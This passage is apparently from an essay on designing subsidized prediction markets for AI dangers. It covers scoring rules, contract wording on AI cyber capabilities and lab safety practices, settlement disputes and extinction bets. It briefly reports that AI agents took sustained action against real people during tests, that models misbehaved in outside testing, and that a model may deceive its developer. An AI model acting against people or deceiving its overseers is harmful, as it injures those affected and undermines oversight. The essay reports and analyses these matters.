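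Larger penalties could reduce the sponsor's cap much further. Wang and Yu give the best rule when the expected payment is limited but the forecaster's losses are not. For the $50,000 test, their rule pays $50,000 for a correct answer, charges $2,600 for a false alarm and charges $950,000 for missing a real danger. A forecaster who guesses expects to make nothing, and the sponsor never pays more than $50,000. But few researchers could put up $950,000, and anyone with an imperfect test would risk losing it. When the danger is rare, the sponsor has to offer a very large prize or require a very large stake to provide enough incentive.

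Risk aversion makes the problem harder. Liu and Saona give an example in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a common scoring rule, reporting 75% would earn her $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, while reporting 50% would earn her $75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she reports 50%. Liu and Saona find the best rule for such a person, which still has its turning point at the starting estimate. But to use it, the sponsor has to know how risk averse she is, which would be difficult in a market open to strangers.

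V-shaped rules also work badly when several people report in turn. Once someone has moved the forecast above the starting estimate, a second person earns nothing for raising it further, say from 20% to 60%, whereas the logarithmic rule rewards every improvement. Wang and Yu also report simulations in which the logarithmic rule performed well when the sponsor didn't know what research the forecaster would do. Sponsors that open a market to anyone usually don't know this, so the result is a good reason to keep the LMSR.

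Some of this research suggests paying for only one answer. *Brave New Data* (2026) studies an expert who can search for verifiable evidence. The best contract can pay equally for proof of either answer if searching is cheap, but pays for proof of only one if searching is expensive, even when the two answers are otherwise symmetrical. For the capability contract, paying for only one answer would mean paying for a demonstrated attack and nothing for a failed attempt, which is close to a bounty.

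### Bots and news that was coming anyway

We have assumed so far that the tester collects the whole subsidy, but in practice she competes for it with traders who have done no investigation. If nobody has tested the model when the evaluator publishes its report, the first trader to read it, probably a bot, can take up to $755,000.

Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2020), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, compare this to "courtsiding", in which people at tennis matches send results to bettors a few seconds ahead of the broadcast. The bettors profit from information that everyone else would have had seconds later. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, trace this point to a 1971 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who contrasted trading on information that will soon be public with discovering facts that would otherwise stay hidden.

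The LMSR pays the same for six months' warning as for an hour's, though the first could be worth a lot and the second is worth almost nothing. This is a serious problem for the capability contract. It resolves on a report that will become public anyway, so the sponsor can only buy an earlier answer.

Bots can also reduce the value of a test that is already under way. Suppose the researcher has spent half her money when the lab publishes reassuring results, and bots push the price down to 1%. A perfect test in the $755,000 market is now worth $14,100 instead of $50,000. News can also make a test more valuable. If the price had risen to 30%, the test would be worth $154,000. But on average, public news reduces what the investigator can earn.

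One remedy is batch clearing, in which the exchange collects orders for a period and fills them all at a single price, so being a second faster doesn't help. Chen and colleagues simulated a sponsor that divided a fixed budget among monitoring, liquidity and settlement for up to 60 contracts on the release of datasets. Batch clearing brought prices closer to what the evidence supported, and slow traders went from losing 3.4 on average to gaining 9.2. When Claude models read the news and supplied the beliefs, batch clearing still improved the market overall, but slow traders no longer made money. Batch clearing also makes everyone wait for their trades, and it can't stop the sponsor from paying for a report that everyone has just read.

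### Duplicated tests

Suppose two researchers each pay $50,000 for the same perfect test, and each has an even chance of finishing first. Each expects to earn $25,000 from trading, and so loses $25,000 on average. If both foresee this, both may decide not to run the test. For both to break even on average, the sponsor would have to double b, which raises its average loss to $100,000 and its maximum loss to $1.5 million for a single answer.

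Schoenebeck and colleagues analyze a model in which each researcher can buy a chance of learning the answer, and only the first to trade gets paid. In one version, the chance rises in proportion to spending. If two or more researchers compete in that version, the race costs them as much as the answer is worth. If certainty costs a third of the answer's value, a planner could keep 44% of the value by having two researchers do equal amounts of work, or 67% by hiring only one.

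One proposed design pays each person for what her report adds to everyone else's. Two researchers with identical perfect results would then earn nothing, so people have a reason to avoid work that others are probably doing. A second design also accounts for how long each report improved the forecast, which removes the reward for reporting something an hour before it becomes public. Both designs need a purpose-built market in which each person reports only once, and a tester can't know what her result will earn until she knows what others found.

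The opposite problem arises when two pieces of evidence are worth more together than apart. One employee may know the day safety testing was due to finish, and another the day the lab approved the release, but neither fact reveals much alone. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) summarizes earlier research showing that traders reveal complementary information like this late, because each gains by letting the other go first. A larger subsidy doesn't remove that incentive, since it also raises the reward for waiting.

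### Copying, capital and partial disclosure

When someone trades on a public market, other people can also infer that the trader may know something. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites the classic argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that prices can't be perfectly informative if information is costly. If the price instantly revealed everything a researcher had learned, she could never recover what she spent learning it.

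Under the LMSR, she can protect herself by making one large trade that moves the price to her own belief and leaves nothing for copiers. But this takes a lot of money. In the $755,000 market, a tester with $5,000 to stake can expect to make only $4,200 from a perfect test. With $100,000 she can expect to make $29,000, and even with $1 million she can expect slightly less than $50,000. If she finds that the danger is real, her $5,000 moves the price from 5% to only 6.9%, and anyone who guesses why she bought can take most of the remaining profit.

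She could borrow money or sell her results to a richer trader, but the lender or buyer would want to see the evidence first and might then trade without her. The sponsor could lend stakes to traders like her, but it would then bear the losses of those who guessed wrong, which a loss cap is supposed to prevent. Hiding trades would also help her. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) models a market in which privacy raises informed traders' profits at the market maker's expense. To hide trades, the sponsor of an LMSR market would also have to hide the price for a while, even though the price is what it is paying for.

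A tester can also profit twice by disclosing only part of what she knows. Suppose the model fails the exercise three times and completes it on the fourth attempt. She sells a few contracts at 5 cents and publishes only the three failures. Other traders push the price down to 2 cents, and she then buys back what she sold and keeps buying. Moving the price from 2 cents to $1 earns her up to $231,000 more than moving it from 5 cents. The sponsor's loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the first and last prices. The extra profit comes from the traders who believed her. They will be slower to trust published tests afterwards, and in the meantime the market price makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

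### Money locked up until resolution

Traders' stakes stay in the market until the contract resolves, unless they sell their positions to someone else. At 4% interest, nobody will pay more than about 96 cents for a "no" contract with a year to run, even if every trader knows that the model is harmless. The price of the capability contract therefore can't fall much below 4%, which a sponsor could easily misread as a small remaining danger.

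The delay also reduces the reward for testing, because the tester gives up interest while she waits. In the $755,000 market, this lowers her gain after a negative result from $12,900 to about $400. Her expected profit before the test falls from $50,000 to about $36,000, even if she has all the capital she needs.

Paying traders interest on their stakes solves most of this. If the exchange keeps the money in Treasury bills and passes on the return, the sponsor pays nothing extra, although the exchange gives up income it might have kept. If the sponsor has to pay the interest itself, $800,000 of stakes would cost it $32,000 a year at 4%. Traders betting against each other would receive part of that, whether or not they had investigated anything.

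### Changing the subsidy over time

A sponsor can open with a small subsidy, so that correcting the opening price costs it little, and raise b later to pay for new research. Suppose the market opens at 50% with a cap of $5,000 on the sponsor's loss, and traders expect to make $3,600 by bringing the price down to 5%. The sponsor then raises b to $252,000 at that price. Each increase in b raises the most the sponsor can lose if the event happens by the amount of the increase times ln(1/price), so its total cap is about $738,000. Its average loss is about $54,000, compared with $175,000 if the full b had applied from the start.

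The main drawback of raising b is delay. Someone who already knows that the danger is real could make at most $21,600 before the increase and up to $755,000 after it, so she will wait if she expects one. A manipulator could also push the price back up to 50% just before the increase, at an expected loss of $3,600, and sell afterwards for an expected gain of about $125,000. The sponsor should therefore raise b in small steps at unannounced times, and only when the price has been stable, although this makes it harder for honest researchers to plan around the subsidy.

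Near an announcement, the sponsor needs to lower the reward for information instead. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan, 2014) shows how to lower the reward for a piece of information as it becomes less useful, while keeping the current prices and the original loss cap. If the sponsor cut b to a tenth a week before the evaluator's report, the first person to read it could make at most $75,500 instead of $755,000. Anyone who finished a real test that week would also earn a tenth as much.

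Closing the market just before the report removes the bots' profit, but it also keeps out late evidence and prevents traders from selling if they need their money. The sponsor also has to know when the news is coming, which is realistic when an evaluator has set a publication date but not when a journalist discovers that a lab skipped its tests. In a market on several related questions, a method by Dudík and colleagues lets the sponsor remove the reward for one answer and leave the rest open. For example, the sponsor could stop paying for news of a model's release while still paying for evidence of what the model can do.

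Chen and colleagues' simulation also suggests that the order of spending matters. Perfect liquidity improved their measure of market quality by 0.37 when they added it before any other improvement, but by nothing when they added it last. Better information improved it by 0.09 when added first and 0.33 when added last, because evidence has little effect on a price until people can trade on it. They also found that paying an automated monitor for each report, instead of for new evidence, filled the record with repeats and raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. These were artificial markets on dataset releases, so the numbers won't transfer to AI dangers, but a sponsor that pays for evidence outside the market should expect people to be tempted to submit repeats there too.

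### One sponsor pays and everyone reads the price

Even a well-designed subsidy may cost more than the answer is worth to any single sponsor. Suppose a hospital network would lose $1 million in an attack if the model proved capable of one, and could prevent this by spending $200,000 on security. If the chance that the model is capable is 5%, the network's expected loss is $50,000, which is less than the protection costs, so it doesn't buy the protection. A perfect test would save it $800,000 in the 5% of cases where the danger is real, so the test is worth $40,000 to the network, and it should not pay $50,000 for it.

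Two such networks would together gain $80,000 from the test, so it is worth running. But the market price is public, so each network would prefer the other to pay. Insurers, governments and rival labs could also read it for free. Economists call such information a public good and expect private buyers to provide too little of it.

The beneficiaries could pool their money, for example by making pledges that take effect only if the total reaches $755,000. Somebody would have to organize this, and each beneficiary could still decline to pledge in the hope that the others would reach the total. Showing the market price only to subscribers would give people a reason to pay, but the traders have to see it too and could pass it on. A charity or a government wants many people to see the price, and it can count the benefit to all the hospitals when it sets b, so it is more likely than a private buyer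 to find the subsidy worthwhile.

A sponsor that pays only for its own benefit should also consider which price changes would affect its decisions. The hospital network would act only above 20%, so a fall from 5% to 1% is useless to it, but the LMSR still pays traders for that fall. Wang and Yu show that any decision of this kind can be turned into a proper scoring rule that pays exactly what better information is worth to the decision-maker. Under the hospital's rule, traders would earn nothing for price changes that stay below 20%. Other readers might value those changes, but the hospital has no reason to pay for them.

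## Writing contracts on AI capabilities and lab practices that can be settled

Even a generous subsidy attracts few informed traders if they doubt the contract will pay when they are right. The wording has to define the event, specify who decides whether it happened, and cover the borderline cases likely to arise. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that would have produced several such cases for a contract on network attacks.

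### The capability contract

AISI tests AI models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every run they completed. Suppose an exchange had offered a contract on "Will GPT-6.2 Astra be able to hack a company network on its own in 2026?" Holders of yes contracts would point out that the model succeeded in all 12 runs without human help, and that AISI had planted no weakness for it to find.

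Holders of "no" contracts would also have a reasonable case, based on facts in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off, on a simulated network that no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the model more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The question has no rule for whether any of these facts affects how it resolves.

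A usable version settles these points in advance:

> This contract pays $1 if AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports by June 30, 2027 that [model] reached the final objective of Zero Energy in at least half of its attempts, out of ten or more. It pays nothing if the first qualifying report gives a lower success rate. Only the first version of the model that either body reports on counts, whether or not it has safeguards. The model may start with a foothold inside the network. Nobody may help it after the opening instruction, and it may use only the software and amount of computing that the evaluator allows every model. Attempts cut short by an equipment fault do not count. If neither body publishes a qualifying report by the deadline, the exchange cancels all trades and refunds the money.

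The contract needs a threshold success rate because models often succeed only some of the time. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an easier range, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. The most capable models had completed it in six and seven. A contract that required only one success would pay out for all three, and its result would depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 65% of ten-attempt tests and in 96% of thirty-attempt tests. Requiring success in half of the attempts makes the number of attempts matter less, although a model with a true success rate of 50% would still miss the threshold in 38% of ten-attempt tests.

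The clause on versions prevents a different dispute, over which version of a model counts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A later AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports six of ten for a newer version with the same name. If a contract had asked whether "Claude Mythos Preview" could succeed in at least half of its attempts, traders could have defended either answer.

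"Unaided" needs a definition because the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live corporate network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. The model ranked 15th then matched Mythos when the firm gave it an attack harness, a program that helps a model carry out an intrusion. Computing limits also affect results. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for each attempt on The Last Ones, and expected results to keep improving above that limit.

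The deadline applies to publication because outsiders can't see when a test took place. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13 and published the result on December 1. A contract that closed on November 30 without mentioning publication would have left traders arguing over which date counted. Evaluators also revise their reports. CAISI released its Kimi K3 assessment on July 23 and updated it on August 12, so the contract should say whether later corrections count. Waiting 30 days before paying would catch most corrections.

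The evaluator may also publish nothing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one test took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August and resumed most evaluations around October 1. A contract due to settle in September could have failed to pay for reasons unrelated to the model.

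Suppose traders think a model has a 60% chance of passing if someone tests it, and that there is a 50% chance of a report by the deadline. If the contract pays nothing without a report, it should trade at 30 cents. If the exchange refunds everyone instead, the contract should trade at 60 cents, which is closer to what the sponsor wants to know. But refunds halve traders' expected profit, because traders earn nothing when there is no report. Evaluators may also prefer to test models that already look dangerous, in which case the price overstates the risk from untested models.

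A sponsor that mainly wants early warning should count runs with a setup error like AISI's, so the wording above lets the model start with a foothold. The sponsor could instead exclude such runs, but the market would then have refunded everyone after the strongest result AISI had yet published on an autonomous attack.

### The practice contract

A loose version of the practice contract might be worded "Will the lab cut corners on safety in 2027?" Suppose the lab releases a model and states in its report that one test is still running. Traders would disagree about whether this was cutting corners or honest disclosure of a minor delay. Suppose instead that a newspaper quotes two anonymous employees who say that managers skipped a test, and the lab denies it. The wording doesn't specify which of the lab's promises count or whose account is enough to settle the contract.

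A better version would read:

> This contract pays $1 if a listed source finds, by December 31, 2028, that [lab] made [model], which it released last month, available to outside users before recording the results of every test that its safety framework required. The contract uses the attached copy of the framework, taken from the lab's website the day before release. Access for outside evaluators is not a release. The listed sources are a court, the California attorney general, [auditor] and the lab itself, in a signed statement. A legal settlement counts only if the lab admits the facts. If an official investigation is open on December 31, 2028, the deadline moves to December 31, 2029. Without a finding by the deadline, the contract pays nothing.

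The attached copy matters because labs can change their promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may amend the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab could therefore drop a required test, release a model and publish the change weeks later. Without the attached copy, traders would disagree over which framework applied on the day of release.

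The definition of release also follows SB 53, which counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. Use by the lab's own staff doesn't count either, so a sponsor worried about powerful models inside labs would need a separate contract on internal use.

### Who controls the evidence

Both contracts depend on documents that others may choose not to publish, and the lab controls the most detailed ones. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they deploy a new model. They can include this summary in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. System cards can be quick and informative. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra placed the model in the company's highest category of cyber risk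 two weeks before AISI published its own result.

But the lab writes the summary itself, and SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law lets a developer redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it describes the kind of material it removed and why. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab's admission that it skipped a test is therefore strong evidence, but if the card doesn't mention the test, that is only weak evidence that the lab ran it.

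Independent evaluators have less reason to flatter a model, but they often need the lab's help. AISI and CAISI can test a closed model without its safeguards only if the developer switches them off. OpenAI chooses many of its own testers and promised access to Astra for government agencies and "select" safety organizations. CyberScoop reports that after models misbehaved during outside tests, OpenAI also said it would review its procedures for such testing, including how it handles requests for internet access. A lab that dislikes a contract could delay access until the deadline has passed. This problem doesn't arise for models with downloadable weights, because the sponsor can hire a different evaluator without the lab's help.

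Incident reports will rarely settle a contract. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. However, these reports are exempt from public records requests. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers events such as deaths, injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk, but not the release of a model before its tests are finished.

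From January 1, 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's law may be more useful for the practice contract. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. A contract could pay on an auditor's finding if the findings become public and the auditor checks when each test finished. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53, which a state Assembly committee analyzed, would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

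Courts can force people to produce documents and testify, so their findings carry the most weight. But courts are slow, and companies often settle lawsuits without admitting anything. A contract with a one-year deadline that accepts only court findings would therefore trade close to zero, almost regardless of what the lab had done.

Journalists are faster, but relying on their reports to settle contracts can expose them to pressure from traders. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* describes the case of Emanuel Fabian, an Israeli journalist who reported a missile strike near Jerusalem and considered it a minor update. He later learned that his report had become central to settling a Polymarket bet worth more than $23 million. Reporters who cover AI labs could face similar pressure. For the practice contract, press reports are better used as a reason to start an investigation than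 as a finding.

### Disputes on the large platforms

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, describes a dispute over a much simpler question than either of these. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit in a given month. He attended the Pope's funeral in a dark jacket that most news organizations declined to call a suit, so the contract resolved as no. Over the following months he wore similar outfits, and the press began to call them suits.

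Polymarket leaves such decisions to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters stake their coins on an answer, and the losing side forfeits coins to the winners, so each voter does best by predicting how the others will vote. According to the column, the truth is usually the easiest answer to expect others to give. In this case the voters had to choose between their own earlier ruling and newer press reports, and they changed sides several times before settling on no.

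The process failed more seriously in a contract on whether Ukraine would accept an American deal over minerals. Some holders of "yes" shares called for a vote when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few UMA owners were paying attention. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left in the vote, saw that it was too late for voters to switch, and changed the recommendation to "yes". The final vote was 99% for "yes", although the supposed agreement had already collapsed.

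Kalshi has a staff member decide how contracts settle, which is simpler but can still go wrong. Its contract on the audience for the 2025 Oscars was to settle when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid on the first number because its rules required only that a number be published.

Astral Codex Ten points out that Polymarket resolves about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi closer to 5,000, so a few bad cases don't show that most resolutions are unreliable. It attributes all but one of its cases to ambiguous rules rather than a broken process. But AI contracts would probably be harder to resolve than average, because they use technical terms and have few precedents.

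The sponsor should appoint an arbitrator before trading starts rather than take the role itself. In the capability contract, the sponsor would lose far more on a yes than on a no, so traders would suspect any ruling in its favor. The arbitrator could publish decisions on invented cases in advance. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking language models to write the borderline cases, which few people have the patience to do. The arbitrator would still need to check these cases.

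### What a low price means

Even a perfectly worded contract on lab practices can mislead the sponsor, because it pays on what a listed source finds out. Goodell Ugalde argues that prediction markets price whether an event will be publicly recognized, which can differ from whether it happens. The 10-cent price in the first section came from a 50% chance of misconduct and a 20% chance that any misconduct would be discovered. The contract would also trade at 10 cents if the lab had a 10% chance of misconduct and outsiders always caught it, or if the lab had certainly broken its promise but had a 90% chance of hiding it.

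Changes in the price are just as ambiguous. If stricter confidentiality agreements for the lab's staff cut the chance of discovery from 20% to 5%, the price falls from 10 cents to 2.5 cents, and a reader might conclude that the lab had become safer. A new disclosure law could raise the price even as conduct improved.

The sponsor might try to correct for this by refunding traders when nobody investigates. The price would then be the chance that an investigation, if there is one, finds a breach. This equals the chance of a breach only if the investigation happens for reasons unrelated to the lab's conduct, and journalists and regulators mostly investigate labs they already suspect. If they investigate only after receiving good evidence of a breach, the price will be high even when most labs keep their promises.

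### Auditing at random

A sponsor can offer to pay for an audit and decide by lottery whether it takes place. After trading closes, a public random draw, such as a state lottery on a named date, triggers the audit with 10% probability. If the audit goes ahead, the contract pays $1 when the auditor finds that the lab released the model before finishing its tests, and nothing when the auditor finds that it did not. If there is no audit, the exchange cancels every trade.

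A trader can ignore the 90% of cases in which she gets her money back. In the other 10%, she wins if the lab broke its promise, so if she thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, she should pay up to 50 cents. With a perfect auditor, the price equals the chance of misconduct. If the auditor misses one breach in five, the price falls to 40 cents, which is still much more informative than 10 cents.

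The drawback is that traders rarely win anything. Suppose the sponsor opens an LMSR market at 50%. An employee knows that the lab cut its tests short, and she buys until the price reaches 90%. The table shows her position under three designs.

| Design | Sponsor's loss cap | Her stake | Her profit if the audit happens | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | $100,000 | $232,000 | $84,800 | $84,800 |
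| 10% chance of an audit | $100,000 | $232,000 | $84,800 | $8,500 |
| 10% chance, subsidy ten times larger | $1 million | $2.3 million | $848,000 | $84,800 |

To restore her original incentive, the sponsor has to multiply its subsidy by ten, and she has to multiply her stake by ten, to $2.3 million, which few employees have. Even the smaller stake of $232,000 is a problem if trading lasts a year, because the money would earn $9,300 elsewhere at 4% interest, more than she expects to win. The question concerns a model the lab has already released, so trading can close after a month and the draw can take place the next day.

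An employee with only $5,000 to spend expects to make $1,900 on the original practice contract, but she loses her whole stake in the four cases out of five in which nobody discovers the breach. With the random audit, she expects to make only about $480, but she can't lose if the auditor is reliable. Many people would prefer the smaller, safer gain, although $480 is not much compensation for risking a job.

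Random audits suit a sponsor that wants to cover several labs. With $100,000, it could open contracts on ten labs, cap its loss on each at $50,000, and spend $50,000 auditing one lab chosen at random. Only that lab's contract would settle, so the sponsor could never spend more than its budget. Each lab would face a 10% chance of an audit, and the sponsor would have a separate price for each lab's contract.

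The auditor also needs access to the lab. If a refusal cancels the trades, a lab that broke its promise will refuse, so contracts that pay out on a breach will never do so and their price will fall towards zero. If a refusal counts as a breach, the price will also reflect the chance that the lab refuses in order to protect its secrets. The sponsor therefore needs each lab to sign an agreement to admit the auditor before trading opens. Labs that expect to fail the audit are less likely to sign, so the prices may be of little use for judging labs outside the scheme.

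The chance of an audit should not depend on the price. A sponsor will want to audit a lab when the price is high, but this would discourage traders who know that the lab behaved well, because each sale they made would lower the price and make the audit that would pay them less likely. The exchange must also hold all profits until the audit draw. Otherwise, a trader who bought at 50 cents and sold at 70 cents could withdraw money that the exchange would need for refunds.

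### Rewards for causing or hiding the event

A trader can profit by predicting an event or by causing it. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reciting a list of words because traders had bet on whether anyone would say them. Astral Codex Ten puts the market at about $50,000 and reports that Armstrong later called the episode trolling.

In a more worrying case, Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War to settle a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid traders who had bet yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Astral Codex Ten guesses that whoever was responsible made several hundred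 thousand dollars.

An evaluator's engineer could do something similar with the capability contract by giving the model slightly too much access. This can happen by accident, as the setup error in AISI's test shows, so deliberate tampering would be hard to prove. At a 5% opening price, the sponsor's subsidy pays up to $100,000 to someone who makes the model succeed and only $1,700 to someone who makes it fail. Lab staff could also train the model on the exercise. The sponsor can reduce these risks by naming a version that the lab has already finished training, keeping the exercise's details private and using an evaluator that forbids its staff to trade. It could also require a second evaluator to confirm the result, but this would delay payment.

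A contract on lab practices could let someone profit from making a lab less safe. If it covered a future release, the engineer in charge of the last safety test could buy yes contracts, let the test run late and then report the breach herself. At a 10% opening price, $5,000 of contracts would bring her a profit of $29,600. The wording above prevents this by covering only a model that the lab has already released. Traders can no longer cause a breach, but they can still profit by exposing one, which is what the sponsor wants.

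A deadline also lets officials profit from delaying a finding. Suppose a leak has raised the practice contract's price to 60%, and an official knows that the formal finding will be ready on December 30. She could make up to $39,800 by buying "No" contracts and holding the finding back until January. The wording therefore extends the deadline when an investigation is open. A deadline chosen at random after trading ends would also work, because nobody would know how long to wait.

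### Dangerous details in prices

A single trade can reveal secret information. Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large bet on Polymarket raised Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado's probability of winning from 4% to 73%. Anyone watching the price could then guess the winner. According to Astral Codex Ten, the trader, who made about $70,000, may have found a draft of the announcement in a nonpublic part of the Nobel organization's website.

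Criminals might watch a contract on AI dangers. If the capability contract jumped from 5% to 60%, they would learn that a particular model was worth stealing or misusing. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have or add safeguards to them. For such models, the sponsor could limit the contract to unreleased versions, so that the developer gets any warning in time to act on it.

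More specific contracts would reveal more to attackers. Suppose an exchange offered a separate contract for each of twenty commercial security products on whether a model could break into it. The product whose contract had the highest price would be the obvious one to attack. Searching for the flaw might be cheap, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost only $168, according to Constantin. Similarly, a list of contracts on named pathogens would show attackers which ones experts feared most. US rules may bar some of these subjects, as the section on the law explains.

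The capability contract avoids much of this by using an invented company's network and paying on the overall result. It doesn't require the evaluator to publish the attack method, so a report with the dangerous parts removed can still settle it. If traders dispute the result, the arbitrator can read the full evidence in confidence and publish only the decision. A researcher who finds a flaw in a real product should report it privately to the company that can fix it, and a sponsor that wants to learn about such flaws should pay for the reports directly. Delaying publication wouldn't make a market safe for this purpose, because the price would start to move as soon as the researcher traded.

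## Contracts on catastrophes that may leave no one to be paid

Traders who are right about the capability and practice contracts will be around to collect, but some AI safety researchers worry most about events that no one would survive. Suppose an exchange offered a contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction within ten years. Nobody who bought yes could spend the winnings, so a yes contract is worth nothing to a trader who cares only about money. A no contract pays $1 in every future in which she is alive. She should therefore sell yes at any positive price, even if she thinks the chance of extinction is 60%.

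If a sponsor opened this market at 5% under the LMSR and capped its loss at $100,000, sellers would push the price towards zero and collect up to $1,700. People who foresaw the danger would have no reason to trade, even though the sponsor had set aside $100,000 to pay them.

Two kinds of buyer might still keep the price above zero. A speculator could buy yes hoping to resell it at a higher price before the end, but each buyer would need a later one, and the last would get nothing. Someone who wanted to warn the public could also buy yes and accept the loss. The price would then depend on how much people will pay for publicity.

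### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Lesser catastrophes distort prices too, because a dollar may be worth more or less afterwards. Suppose a trader thinks that a catastrophe has probability p, and that a dollar owed to her afterwards is worth v times as much as a dollar owed to her if it doesn't happen. The value of v allows for the chance that the exchange, the courts or the currency has failed. She breaks even on a yes contract at the price

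pv / (pv + 1 − p).

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe happens. The price a trader will pay depends on the catastrophe's probability, p, and on v, the value to her of a dollar promised after the catastrophe relative to a dollar promised otherwise. For extinction, v is zero, so she will pay nothing. If p is 10% and v is 0.1, because she doubts that the exchange would survive, she will pay only about 1 cent. But if she would lose her job and the banks would keep working, she might need money badly afterwards. With v at 3, she will pay 25 cents for the same 10% chance, much as people pay more for insurance than its expected payout. The sponsor doesn't know v, so it can't infer the probability from the price.

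Very good outcomes have a similar effect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. At those odds, the yes side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. But if the growth made them so rich that an extra dollar mattered only half as much to them, the chance would have to be at least 33% for the bet to be worthwhile.

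### Ten years to settlement

Slow settlement would distort prices even if everyone were sure to be paid. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 67.6 cents today. A trader who thinks an event has a 5% chance will therefore pay up to 3.4 cents for "yes" and up to 64.2 cents for "no". Under the LMSR, the two prices add up to $1, so she buys "no" only when "yes" costs more than 35.8 cents. When "yes" costs between 3.4 and 35.8 cents, she doesn't trade. A market that opened at 50% could stop falling at about 36% even if every trader thought the chance was 5%.

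Paying Treasury interest on traders' stakes closes most of this gap, as it does for shorter contracts. It works less well for people who expect AI to make other investments grow much faster. At a 15% return, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 25 cents today, so Treasury interest would not persuade these people to lock up their money. They may also be the people who have thought hardest about advanced AI.

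### Payment in advance

A person who expects the world to end can still profit from a bet if the other party pays her upfront. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to cause human extinction. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

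The bet is in effect a loan that nobody repays after extinction. Let G be what $1 would grow to, after inflation, if the lender invested it elsewhere until the deadline, and let d be the chance that the borrower survives but doesn't pay. The lender breaks even when the probability of extinction is

1 − G / (2(1 − d)).

Caplan describes the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 if he invested it instead.

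*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger and shorter bet made that year. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. The table gives the break-even probability of extinction for both bets.

| Real return elsewhere | 2017 bet, certain repayment | 2017 bet, 10% default | 2024 bet, certain repayment | 2024 bet, 10% default |
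|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 28% | 46% | 40% |
| 4% | 17% | 7% | 42% | 36% |
| 5% | 6% | Lender always loses | 40% | 34% |

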